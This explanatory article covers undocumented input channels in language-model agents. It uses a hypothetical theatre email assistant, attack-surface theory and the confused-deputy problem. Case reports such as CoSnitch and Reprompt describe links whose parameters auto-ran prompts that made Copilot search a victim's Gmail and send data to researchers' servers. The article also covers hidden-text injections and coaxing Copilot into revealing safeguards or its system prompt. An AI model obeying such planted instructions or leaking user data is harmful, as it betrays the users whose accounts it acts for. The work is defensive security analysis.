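# Undocumented input channels in language-model applications

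## What a language-model application takes in

A language-model application is software that sends text or other data to a language model and uses what the model returns. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and programs that summarise a mailbox. Besides the words a user types, such software can pass the model web pages, emails, file names, saved notes and the instructions for other programs, and each can change what the model does next. An input channel is any route by which something outside the model can change the material it receives. An undocumented input channel is one missing from the description of the system that designers use to plan the application's security.

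### One request to an email assistant

A hypothetical assistant can read its user's mailbox and calendar, change calendar entries and fetch web pages. Its user, who manages a small theatre, asks it to move Thursday's meeting with the print shop to a day that suits the shop, and to check when the shop opens. The assistant is an agent, meaning that the model chooses the next step and can call tools. A tool is a function, such as "search mail", that the software around the model runs when the model outputs a request for it.

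For each response, a language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), called its context. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how popular agents assemble a context, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as its main example. The context contains a system prompt and tool descriptions before the user types anything. The system prompt is a fixed block of instructions from the developer about the model's role and rules; Codex's is several hundred lines long. The tool descriptions specify what each tool does and how to call it.

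Tool descriptions can take up a lot of room. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks for at least three or four sentences per tool. When a developer's request includes tools, Anthropic's interface builds one system prompt from general instructions on tool use, the tool definitions, the developer's own system prompt, and the tool configuration, in that order. So if the theatre's assistant uses a calendar tool from an outside company, that company's text comes before the developer's rules in the same system prompt.

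The assistant also keeps notes from earlier sessions, such as "prefers morning meetings". *Raven* (2026) describes an agent system of the same name that picks the two sections of a stored user profile that share the most words with the new message. The system then adds all the sections of general notes, followed by whatever a separate memory search has recalled, which it wraps in a marker labeling it as untrusted. It joins these pieces end to end as plain text. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, reports a similar arrangement in ChatGPT, which gained a long-term memory in May 2024 and places the saved items into the context of later conversations.

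Suppose the theatre also has a folder of supplier contracts. The software retrieves two passages that resemble the request, adds the user's message, and makes its first call to the model.

1. The first context holds the system prompt, tool descriptions, memory, contract passages and the user's message. The model returns a request to search the mailbox for the printer's name.
2. The software runs the search and calls the model again with all of the earlier material plus the printer's latest email. The model returns a request to fetch the web page linked in the email's signature.
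3. The third context adds the text of that page, opening hours included. The model requests the calendar.
4. The fourth adds two weeks of calendar entries, some of which came from other people's invitations. The model requests a change to Thursday's entry.
5. The fifth adds the calendar's confirmation. The model returns an answer for the user and no tool request, so the loop ends.

One message from the user has brought in text written by the printer, by whoever maintains the print shop's website, and by everyone who sent an invitation for those two weeks. This is a short run, since Tirmazi and colleagues note that a single message can set off dozens of rounds.

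Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, write the same loop as two functions. If $m$ is the model and $C_t$ the context at step $t$, the model's output is $O_t = m(C_t)$, and a processing function $f$ builds the next context from that output, the old context and the step number: $C_{t+1} = f(O_t, C_t, t)$. They treat the model as keeping nothing between calls, so once the application is running, outside text can affect the model only by getting into some $C_t$. Only $f$ and the code that builds the first context can put it there. In principle, a designer could list every input channel by reading those two pieces of code, but both call other software (the mail provider's interface, the page fetcher, the calendar service) and pass along what it returns. Tirmazi and colleagues list messages, model responses and tool results as parts of an agent's working state,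 and add a fourth entry for anything else the agent's code has tracked, computed or retrieved.

When the material accumulated in a long session exceeds the model's input limit, the software replaces it with a selection or a summary, and later summaries build on earlier ones. A phrase from the printer's email could remain in such a summary with nothing to show that the printer wrote it.

### One sequence, many writers

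Developers usually supply the input as a list of messages, each labeled with a role: system, user, or assistant. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which distributes open models, the software converts this list into one token sequence and adds control tokens that mark where a message begins or who is speaking. These tokens differ even between two chat models built from the same base, Mistral-7B, and either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong set. The boundary between speakers is therefore a convention that a model learns in training. Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation* explains that the software concatenates every message in the conversation so far and passes on the result as one stand-alone sequence.

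Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that ordinary programs can give each kind of input its own isolated interface, whereas an agent keeps all its inputs in a single context with separators between them. The software around the model can still keep a provenance label, which records where a piece of data came from, but the model can use the label only if the software has written it into the tokens the model receives.

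The table sets out who can write to each part of the theatre assistant's context.

| Part of the context | Who writes it by design | Who else can get text into it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | Anyone whose text the developer's code inserts there |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, the user or an outside toolmaker | Anyone who gains control of the toolmaker's server |
| User message | The user | The author of anything the user pastes in |
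| Retrieved documents | The theatre's staff | Anyone who can add or edit a file in the folder |
| Tool result: email | The user's correspondents | Anyone who has the address |
| Tool result: calendar | The user and her colleagues | Anyone whose invitation the calendar accepts |
| Tool result: web page | The site's owner | People who post comments or reviews there |
| Stored memory | The application itself | Anyone whose text was in the context when the application saved a note |

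Untrusted input is input that someone other than the user or the developer can write or alter. Most rows of the table contain some. Wang and colleagues sort an agent's inputs slightly differently. In their scheme, system and user prompts generally count as trusted and tool results as untrusted. Retrieved documents and training data count as partly trusted, because most researchers treat them as safe but some do not. Tool descriptions do not fit neatly into any of these categories. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a common standard for connecting models to tools, advises developers to consider descriptions of a tool's behaviour untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Memory is also hard to classify. It looks internal because the application writes it, but Rehberger found that websites, documents and images could cause ChatGPT to save instructions in its memory.

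Model developers try to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level so that the model can settle conflicts among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The ranking helps only as far as the model can identify the source of each passage, which it has to infer from the single sequence it receives.

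### What the word "email" covers

In a sketch of the assistant, the printer's message would probably be one box or one arrow with the word "email" on it. The message itself has at least six places for text:

- the subject line;
- the display name, which mail programs show beside or instead of the address, and which the sender chooses freely;
- the visible body;
- markup in the body, since many emails use HTML, the language of web pages, with room for comments, image captions and text too small or too pale to notice;
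- the file name of an attachment;
- the text inside the attachment, which may have hidden layers of its own.

An attachment can also be another email, in which case the list starts again.

Software that reads a mailbox handles a longer list of inputs. Microsoft's reference for programs that read Outlook mail lists about thirty properties for each message, with attachments and extensions in separate collections. Many of these properties are dates, flags and identifiers that can't hold a sentence, but several give the sender additional places to put text. The reply-to field is separate from the sender field, and the first 255 characters of the body are repeated in a preview. A filter that cleans only the body leaves the preview text unfiltered.

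Two assistants can also give their models different text from the same email if their code requests it in different formats. Microsoft's interface returns the body as HTML by default, so developers who want plain text must request it. Another option returns the whole message in MIME, the format used to send email.

The list also has no natural end. IETF's *Internet Message Format* (2024), a draft revision of the basic email standard, allows a free-text "Comments" field alongside the subject. It also lets senders add fields with new names and any text, and it doesn't define what those fields mean. A designer can therefore list the fields that a particular program passes on, but not every field an email might contain.

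### Prompt injection

Text in any of these places can carry a prompt injection, which is input that makes the model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend it to follow. Rehberger credits the discovery to Preamble, which reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". Riley Goodside published examples against GPT-3 that September. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem after SQL injection, an older attack on programs that build database commands by joining strings. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form.

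An attacker using direct prompt injection addresses the model as its user, while one using indirect prompt injection plants instructions in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The theatre manager could attack her own assistant directly, but she has little reason to. A stranger with her email address can attempt an indirect attack without logging in. Greshake and colleagues anticipated roughly this case, an assistant that reads mail, has access to personal data and can send messages. They also described a method that falls between the two, in which a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into the chat.

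Papers differ on which borderline cases count as indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues counted text planted in a retrieval database as indirect, but Wang and colleagues later put it under a separate heading, supply-chain prompt injection. Bazinska and colleagues include tool definitions among the indirect routes. For a list of input channels, including each route matters more than which heading it goes under.

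### The description that security work relies on

That list normally belongs in a threat model, which is a structured account of what a system contains, who might attack it and how, and what its builders will do about it. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, from a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, says that most threat models include a description of the system, a list of assumptions that someone can check later, a list of threats, an action for each threat, and a way to verify the result. The other parts depend on the description, because a team is unlikely to propose a threat against a channel that the description omits.

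Teams often draw the description as a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, its data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them. In the theatre assistant's diagram, the user, the mail provider, the calendar service and the web would be outside parties, the assistant's code and the model would be processes, and the memory would be a data store. The diagram also shows trust boundaries, which are lines where data passes between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises that software may need to validate or block data that crosses these boundaries.

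The same guidance describes the diagram as a simplified view, with just enough detail to show the system's security properties and its attack surface (the parts through which an attacker can send data in or get data out). A Microsoft training page, *Data-flow diagram elements*, warns that failing to account for every part of a system risks vulnerabilities in the finished product. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but they conflict. Somebody has to decide which details to drop, and the thirty properties of an email are an obvious candidate. Where to draw the boundary is also a judgement. The mailbox belongs to the user, so a designer might well put it on the trusted side, although strangers write much of what is in it.

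### Three ways a channel can be undocumented

Sometimes the interface appears in no documentation. Suppose a programmer on the assistant's team once set up a web address for testing, and any line of text posted there goes into the next context. The product ships with the address still working. No manual or diagram mentions it, so a reviewer can find it only by inspecting the code or probing the running system. Old standards can have a milder version of this problem. According to the email draft, messages have used syntax whose interpretation was never documented. The draft tries to document much of this syntax and requires receiving software to keep accepting it.

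In other cases the field is well known, but the designers do not realise that it reaches the model. Say the team decides that attachments are too risky and has its code discard their contents. The code still passes on the file names so that the assistant can tell the user what arrived. A sender can then write a sentence to the model by giving a file a long name. Microsoft documents the attachments, and the team's own diagram may show them with a note that the assistant ignores them. To find this channel, someone must trace each field from the mailbox to the finished context. Field names can also mislead. Microsoft's "hasAttachments" property is false when a message's only attachments are images or files placed within the body, so a check that relies on it would let those through.

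Last, the model may read a form of the content that people do not see. The theatre manager sees two lines about brochure proofs in the printer's email. The email's HTML contains a third line, in white on a white background, and the assistant's code passes the HTML to the model. The team may have listed the email body as a channel, marked it as untrusted and read a hundred sample messages without learning that such a line was possible. Other content can hide text too. Greshake and colleagues got instructions that were invisible to the user into Bing Chat from an open web page, and Rehberger describes a set of Unicode characters that models interpret but screens do not display. A reviewer has to compare what the screen shows with the exact text in the context, character by character if necessary.

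## Theory: why the list of inputs is hard to complete

A reviewer who traces fields and compares screens with contexts will find input channels one at a time, and needs a way to know when the list is complete. For ordinary software, researchers have worked out what a complete list would contain, and for one commercial product they built a tool that generates much of that list. Several assumptions behind that work do not hold for agents.

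### Attack surface as three sets

Early measurements of attack surface relied on experience. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) compared versions of Windows by counting 20 kinds of feature that attackers tend to use, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts. It did not claim to cover every dimension of an attack surface. A follow-up study of Linux aimed to be more systematic, starting from every action that users can see and every resource that those actions touch. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) reports that listing all of these was impractical, so the researchers went back to the record of past attacks and drew 14 classes from it, a method that leaves out any route nobody has attacked yet.

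The 2007 paper replaced the record of attacks with a definition, which Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, set out in full. They place a system $s$ in an environment $E_s = \langle U, D, T \rangle$, where $U$ is a user who stands for the attacker, $D$ is a store of data, and $T$ is the set of other systems around $s$. The attack surface of $s$ is then a triple of sets, $\langle M, C, I \rangle$:

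- $M$ contains the entry points and exit points, which are the methods (named pieces of the program's code) that receive data from the environment or send data to it.
- $C$ contains the channels, meaning the connections through which a user or another system communicates with $s$, such as network sockets.
- $I$ contains the untrusted data items. These are files, cookies, database records and other lasting data that the attacker can also reach, and that an entry point reads or an exit point writes.

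This definition of a channel is narrower than that of an input channel. One connection to a mail server counts once in $C$, although it carries subject lines, file names and everything else in an email.

A method is a direct entry point if it gets data from outside in one of three ways: a user or another system calls it and passes it data, it reads from the data store, or it calls another system and receives a reply. An indirect entry point is defined recursively as a method that receives data from a direct entry point or from another indirect one. In Manadhata and Wing's example, a web server has a public method that accepts login details and passes them to a method in an authentication module. The public method is a direct entry point, and the module's method is an indirect one.

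Files and other lasting data have their own set because an attacker can use them without being connected to the system. The attacker can write to a file that the system reads later, perhaps in a different run. Data that exists only during a call needs no separate set because $M$ already includes the entry point that receives it.

For ordinary code, software can compile much of this list. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, built a tool that draws a Java program's call graph, a map of which methods call which, and marks every method that calls another system or one of Java's input and output routines. They counted 63, 67 and 75 entry and exit points in three successive versions of a service made by the business-software company SAP. Someone must first give the tool the names of the routines to look for. The more precise of its two ways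 of drawing the call graph does not scale to large programs, and the other scales but overestimates the attack surface.

### The definition applied to the email assistant

Applied to the theatre's assistant, the definition gives a list that fits in a small table.

| Part of the definition | In the theatre's assistant |
|---|---|
| Direct entry points | Code that receives the manager's message, searches mail, reads the calendar, fetches pages, and loads saved notes and contracts |
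| Indirect entry points | Code that joins these pieces into a context, the call to the model, and every tool the model can then request |
| Exit points | Code that shows the answer, changes the calendar, saves notes, and sends search terms or page addresses to other systems |
| Channels | Connections to the manager's screen, the mail provider, the calendar service and the web |
| Untrusted data items | The saved notes and the contract folder, if outsiders can get text into them |

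A call graph that starts from the program's public methods would find the forgotten test address that isn't in any manual. But the resulting list of methods would miss the attachment's file name and the white text in the email, because it leaves out the fields within a reply. It would also count the page fetcher as one entry point, whether the fetcher can reach ten pages or the whole web.

Identifying the indirect entry points also helps the designer less than it would in ordinary code. In the web server, login details reach the authentication module and probably never reach the code that resizes pictures, so a designer can concentrate on the methods that receive them. In the assistant, the printer's email goes into the context, and anything in the context can affect any later tool request, so every tool counts as an indirect entry point after the first email.

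Deciding which inputs deserve the most attention is also difficult. For the SAP service, Manadhata and colleagues weighted inputs by the average severity of the attacks that SAP's own threat modelling had linked to each source. They gave a weight of 35 to data that a caller passes in directly, 18 to data from a store, and 1 to data returned by another system. They say that the right weights depend on the system, and these may well have suited the SAP service. In the email assistant, almost everything that strangers write comes back from another system (the mail provider, the calendar service or a website), so the same weights would rank the main routes for indirect prompt injection lowest.

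The definition also takes the environment as given. Manadhata and Wing compare two systems only within the same environment, and their central theorem depends on this. According to the theorem, if one system's attack surface includes all of another's and more, and the systems are otherwise alike, then the system with the larger surface is open to every potential attack on the other and at least one more. An agent's environment is hard to write down beforehand because the agent picks parts of it while it runs.

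### How the set of writers grows during a run

An ordinary program's code determines what it reads. A payroll program opens the same staff file every month, and nothing written in the file can make it open a different one unless a programmer provided for that. Browsers and search-engine crawlers do follow links they find in pages, but a programmer wrote the rule for following them, and a reviewer can read that rule.

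With an agent, the model chooses what to read each time. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that there is "no fixed program to analyze", since an agent in effect produces many programs as it runs. In their example, an agent has to summarise one issue (a report of a bug or task) on GitLab, a site for software projects. It reads the issue, finds that it depends on a second one, and decides to summarise both. The user would probably be pleased, but whoever wrote the first issue has influenced what the agent read next.

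Wang and colleagues call a task context-dependent if the agent's action $a_t$ at step $t$ depends on the observation $o_{t-1}$ from its environment one step earlier. Choosing the next document is one such action.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how quickly the possible writers multiply. Suppose every document has three outside writers who appear in no other document, and refers to ten further documents through links, attachments or mentions. The agent starts with one email thread and follows two references from each document it reads.

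| Step | Documents the agent reads | Writers in the context so far | Documents it could have read | Possible writers so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 33 |
| 3 | 4 | 21 | 100 | 333 |

With $w$ writers per document and $b$ references, the number of possible writers after $k$ steps is

$$w(1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{k-1}).$$

Real documents share writers and refer to each other, which would lower the total. A page with public comments could raise it by thousands. If the agent has a search tool, it can open documents that no earlier document mentions, so $b$ has no obvious limit.

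The assistant's code and the set $M$ stay the same from step 1 to step 3, but the set of people whose text might reach the model grows. A designer planning before the run has to consider the last column, since nobody yet knows which references the agent will follow. The writers in the first thread also have an advantage over everyone else because they choose some of the references. One of them can link to a page that belongs to an attacker who has never written to the theatre.

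Routes from inputs to actions also multiply. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), when developers add tools, memory, credentials and links to other agents, the attack surface grows with the product of the additions rather than their sum. This is closer to right for the number of routes through the system. An assistant that reads from five kinds of source and has three tools that change or send something has 15 pairs of source and tool, and a sixth source adds three more. The claim seems too strong for the number of ways in, since adding a calendar adds only one.

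This growth is not inevitable. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that writes its program in advance, and in 616 of 627 runs no text retrieved from a website reached a model while the program ran. But fixing the plan in advance can rule out useful work. Of 41 published defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 34 could not support context-dependent tasks. For example, an agent that may plan only from the user's message can't set up software by following the instructions in the software's "read me" file.

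### Any text is a valid input

A designer can check the inputs themselves instead of trying to list everyone who might write them. If a program accepts only inputs of a known and harmless form, it matters much less who sent them. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) develops this idea under the name language-theoretic security. It treats the inputs that a program should accept as a language in the mathematical sense, a set of strings. The code that handles input is then a recogniser, a machine that accepts the strings in the set and should reject the rest.

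Some languages need more powerful recognisers than others. A machine with a fixed number of states can check a record of fixed length. Checking brackets nested to any depth also requires memory that can grow with the nesting. For the most expressive languages, no program can correctly tell, for every string, whether it belongs to the language. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to keep input formats much simpler than that, and argue that a system whose inputs are too complex to parse can't be secure in practice.

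*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes Dejector, which applies this approach to SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. Dejector starts with the queries an application legitimately sends, cuts the database's grammar down to the rules those queries need, and generates a recogniser from those rules. The recogniser rejects a query if an attacker's input has changed its structure to one outside the legitimate set. Dejector uses the database's own grammar because a checker with a slightly different one might pass a string that the database then interprets differently.

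Such differences in interpretation can be serious. Sassaman and colleagues found names in website identity certificates that the issuing authority interpreted as one site and some browsers interpreted as another. An email filter and a language model can likewise interpret an email differently if the filter checks the visible text and the model receives the HTML.

A language model produces some output for any token sequence that fits within its length limit, so it has no grammar to cut down. Its input language, in the theory's terms, is every such sequence, which makes it very easy to recognise. Sassaman and colleagues divide input handling into two problems: whether the string is well formed, and whether it then moves the program into a valid next state. The second problem is the hard one for language models. The designers of a network protocol can write down the valid state changes, but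 nobody has a comparable specification of what a model should do after it reads a particular email.

Checking the format still helps when the application needs only a simple value. If the print shop publishes its opening time as a separate data field, ordinary code can accept a time between 00:00 and 23:59 and discard anything else. That leaves 1,440 possible inputs, none of which can contain a written instruction, although the shop, or someone who has broken into its website, could still give the wrong time. But if the theatre manager wants a summary of the printer's letter, the software has to accept prose, and checking that the letter is prose would not filter out instructions.

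### Instructions and data

Prompt injection was named after SQL injection. David C, technical director for platforms research at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison is dangerous.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it, such as a request for the customer with a certain name, and supplies the name separately. The database parses the command before it handles the name, so it never interprets the name as part of the command. David C argues that a language model has nothing equivalent. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and no rule inside it marks some of them as commands and others as data. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and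 the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Both the recruiter's request and the hidden line reach the model as text. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix like parameterised queries.

In ordinary software, a designer can often decide that a field is harmless because the program only stores or displays it. In their 2003 model, Howard and colleagues singled out "executables", data that some program will interpret and act on, and "carriers", such as emails, that transport them. Only a limited group of programs, including browsers, mail programs and scripting engines, could interpret executables. For an agent, any sentence can work as an executable, with the model as its interpreter. The list of inputs is therefore longer, and the designer can no longer leave out a field on the grounds that it contains only a customer's comments.

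A model that predicts tokens could in principle learn to ignore every instruction in every email, so token prediction alone does not prove that a model will always confuse instructions and data. Developers do train models in that direction, and David C mentions that marking passages as data can make injection harder, but nobody can currently guarantee the result. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a check that works 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can search for inputs that make it fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several American universities and other organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The conjecture rests mainly on attackers' long record of success against such defences, which is decent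 evidence but not proof.

Even perfect separation would not be enough, because an agent has to follow some outside instructions, such as a tool's documentation, which exists to change how the agent behaves. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with a web page that loads scripts from other sites. A browser can limit what each script may do, partly because it usually knows the address the script came from. The source of an instruction in an agent's context is much harder to establish, so a rule such as "follow the toolmaker's instructions but not the printer's" is difficult to enforce.

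### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, with an older kind of failure unrelated to language. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would save debugging notes. The company also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so the operating system gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory.

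The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy insists that the code for saving debugging notes was correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong when somebody gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. Hardy asks, "How can we foresee such problems?" To notice this one, the company would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

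The same thing can happen to the theatre's assistant. Suppose its first version can only read mail and write summaries, so a planted instruction could do little more than spoil a summary. A year later, the team lets the assistant change the calendar. The code that reads mail is the same, but every sender can now try to move the theatre's meetings. The old description of the inputs may still be accurate, but the judgement about which inputs matter is out of date.

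Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the company would give it another for the statistics. The compiler would have to use one of the two for each write, so a user's request could never use the company's permission. David C thinks this kind of remedy does not work for the model itself, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". When the model requests a calendar change, nothing in the request reliably shows whether the manager's message or the printer's email led to it. The centre therefore advises limiting the harm that a confused model can do.

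### What a log of the context can settle

Developers can address much of this problem by monitoring the context, because all outside text has to pass through it, including text from sources they cannot list. Each context is finite and the software already holds it in memory, so the software can save a copy. David C similarly suggests that developers may need to log the model's full input and output, along with its use of tools.

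Such a log would contain everything exactly as the assistant passed it on, including the attachment's file name and the white line in the printer's email. A tester can also use it to find undocumented channels by putting a different nonsense word in each field of a trial email, running the assistant, and searching the log for the words. If the word from the file name appears, the file name is an input channel, even if the diagram omits it.

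The logging code has to be correct, however. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) observes that current work on agent safety examines an agent's inputs or outputs and assumes the code between them is correct. That code would also keep the log, and if it saves the messages before a later step adds to them, the log is incomplete. A developer who rents access to a model may be unable to see the last step. Anthropic's interface, for example, adds general instructions on tool use after it receives the developer's request. If the input includes an image, the log needs the image itself, because a caption would not show text hidden in the image.

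Even a complete log may not establish who wrote the text. It can show that the mail provider returned a message from the printer's address, but the printer may have pasted a paragraph from a supplier, who had copied it from a website. Saved notes are harder to trace, because the model wrote them itself after reading something else. Using several agents adds more steps to trace. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, one agent reads an attachment with instructions to request a refund, and a second agent pays it because the first one requested it. The second agent's log would show a request from the first agent. Someone would have to match the two logs to find the attachment, and even then they would have its text and perhaps its sender, but not necessarily its author.

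A log also can't show what might arrive later, for example if the print shop changes its website. In the illustration above, the log of one run would contain text from 21 of the 333 possible writers. More trial runs would include more of them, but an attacker needs only one route that the trials missed.

Software could check each context before the model reads it, without waiting for the log, which would cover every source, listed or not. This would apply complete mediation, an old principle in security engineering that every request crossing a boundary must pass a check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the principle to the actions an agent requests, where a rule can state definitely whether a program may open a file. To check a paragraph of an email, the software would need a rule that separates harmful sentences from harmless ones, but the same sentence can be either. A stranger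 might send "Please move Thursday's meeting to Friday" as an attack to empty the theatre's office, while the same sentence from the printer would be an ordinary request.

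## Case reports: links and URL parameters that become prompts

Several assistants let a web address supply the text of the user's message, so whoever writes the link can write in the user's name. If the theatre assistant allowed this, someone else could write the manager's message, which looks like the safest part of the context and which Wang and colleagues' scheme would generally count as trusted.

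A web address, or URL, can carry text in two places after the name of the site and page. A question mark introduces the query string, a set of named values called parameters, which the browser sends to the site. Search engines commonly use a parameter named `q` for the search terms. A # sign introduces the fragment, which the browser does not send to the site. The browser usually uses it to scroll to a particular place on the page.

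### CoSnitch

Microsoft Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, accepted links with a `q` parameter. The text after `q` appeared in the prompt box, and the user still had to press Enter. This is a reasonable feature, since a help page can suggest a question that the user can read before sending. *CoSnitch* (2026), a report from the data-security software vendor Varonis, describes a second, undocumented parameter, `autorun`. A link containing both parameters made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded.

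The second parameter removed the user's only chance to read the prompt and reject it, although it carried no text to the model.

In Varonis' tests, clicking a link to Microsoft's real website opened Copilot with the victim already signed in. The link contained a prompt instructing Copilot to search the victim's Gmail account, add what it found to the end of a web address, and fetch that address from the researchers' server, which recorded each request and the data in it. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. The prompt finished running even if the victim closed the tab immediately. Varonis also reported that a web page could write to Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page.

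Copilot could read the mailbox because the user had connected it through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use another without the password. According to Varonis, the system treated every call to a connected service as if a user had started it. The permission was genuine and Gmail worked correctly. The fault, as with Hardy's compiler, was that the program used one party's permission to carry out another's request.

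This fault resembles cross-site request forgery, which web developers have long dealt with. In that attack, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is signed in, such as a bank, and the bank's software treats the request as the visitor's own. Sites usually prevent this by requiring a secret value that only their own pages contain. In Copilot, requiring the user to press Enter gave similar protection, but `autorun` skipped that step.

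### Questioning the model

Varonis' researchers say they learned of `autorun` from Copilot. They first asked how to run a prompt without user action, and Copilot replied that this was impossible because prompts require user intent. They then asked about the structure of Copilot's links and what happens when a page loads with text already in the box, phrasing each question as a natural follow-up. Copilot gave a technical reason for each refusal, and in one refusal it named the undocumented parameter, described how it used to behave, and listed the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers built a link from this description, and the prompt ran.

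Varonis calls the technique "meta-hacking" and says it applies to any agent platform that people can talk to. That may be right, but the report offers limited support. Copilot gave the parameter's correct name but was wrong about whether it still worked. Varonis does not establish where the name came from. It might have been in Copilot's training data, in material that Microsoft put into the context, or on a web page. Copilot might also have guessed it, since models do invent plausible names and "autorun" is an obvious choice for a programmer. Varonis also does not say how many other parameters Copilot suggested that turned out not to exist. The conversation supplied a lead, but the evidence that the channel was real comes from testing the link.

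An easy source of leads is still useful to someone who can't read the code. Researchers have obtained other internal details this way. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how he once got past Copilot's refusal to reveal its system prompt by having it print the prompt in German. When he tried again before his talk, Microsoft had blocked the trick.

TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft fixed CoSnitch by telling Copilot not to explain its safeguards. That alone would not have closed the channel, because the link would still have worked for anyone who already knew the parameter. Microsoft's own staff also had a better way to find parameters than questioning Copilot, since they could search the website's code for every parameter it reads. A team that also questions its own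 assistant may find something the search missed, but a refusal or a confident "no" is not evidence that a parameter is inactive.

### Microsoft's record and the press reports

Varonis says it reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025 and that Microsoft shipped the patches on 18 August 2026. Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked* dates the report to November and says Microsoft took a first step in February by stopping `q` from inserting text directly into the prompt box.

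Microsoft Security Response Center's own entry, *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. (CVE numbers identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue.) According to the entry, an attack requires some action by the user, and Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw, so users don't need to do anything. The entry doesn't mention `autorun` or any conversation with Copilot, so those details rely on Varonis' account.

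The entry lists a single affected product, "Copilot Web". Techzine and InternetUA's *Copilot випадково відкрив хакерам секретну команду* (2026) both named Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, and both attribute the story to Ars Technica. Varonis' report names Copilot Personal, and the link it describes leads to the consumer site, but it may have added to the confusion by describing the attack as taking data "from enterprises". An administrator who followed the press reports would have checked the company's Microsoft 365 settings, but the exposed accounts were personal ones that employees might have connected to their work files.

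OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, lists both products. The monitor marks the text as AI-generated. It classes CoSnitch as an "AI Incident" rather than a hazard, partly because Varonis had demonstrated the attack. Microsoft's record is marked "Exploited:No". Anyone who counts incidents from such databases should check whether each entry describes an attack on a victim or a test.

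Microsoft credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft with the finding. The record does not show whether they worked separately or found the same part of the flaw. If they did both, the parameter was not especially hard to find, and an attacker could have found it too.

### Other parts of the address

Five other cases involve the same general route.

| Case | Product | Part of the address that reached the model | Its ordinary purpose |
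|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | The `q` parameter | Supplying a prompt |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | The `q` parameter | Supplying search terms |
| RovoBlast | Atlassian's assistant, Rovo | A parameter, probably `rovoChatPrompt` | Opening a chat with a prompt |
| CometJacking | Perplexity's Comet browser | The query string | Supplying a search or question |
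| HashJack | Assistants in Comet, Edge and Chrome | The fragment | Scrolling to part of a page |

*Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes the first of Varonis' Copilot findings, an attack that needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the researchers extracted the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history. Varonis says it bypassed Copilot's safeguards against this "just by asking twice". BeyondMachines' *Reprompt* dates the report to 31 August 2025 and the patch to 13 January 2026. Microsoft's designers had presumably treated a prompt in a link to their own site as something the user wanted to ask. The CoSnitch report says that `q` alone only fills in the input box, and doesn't explain why Reprompt needed no second parameter. Microsoft may have changed how `q` worked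 between the two tests.

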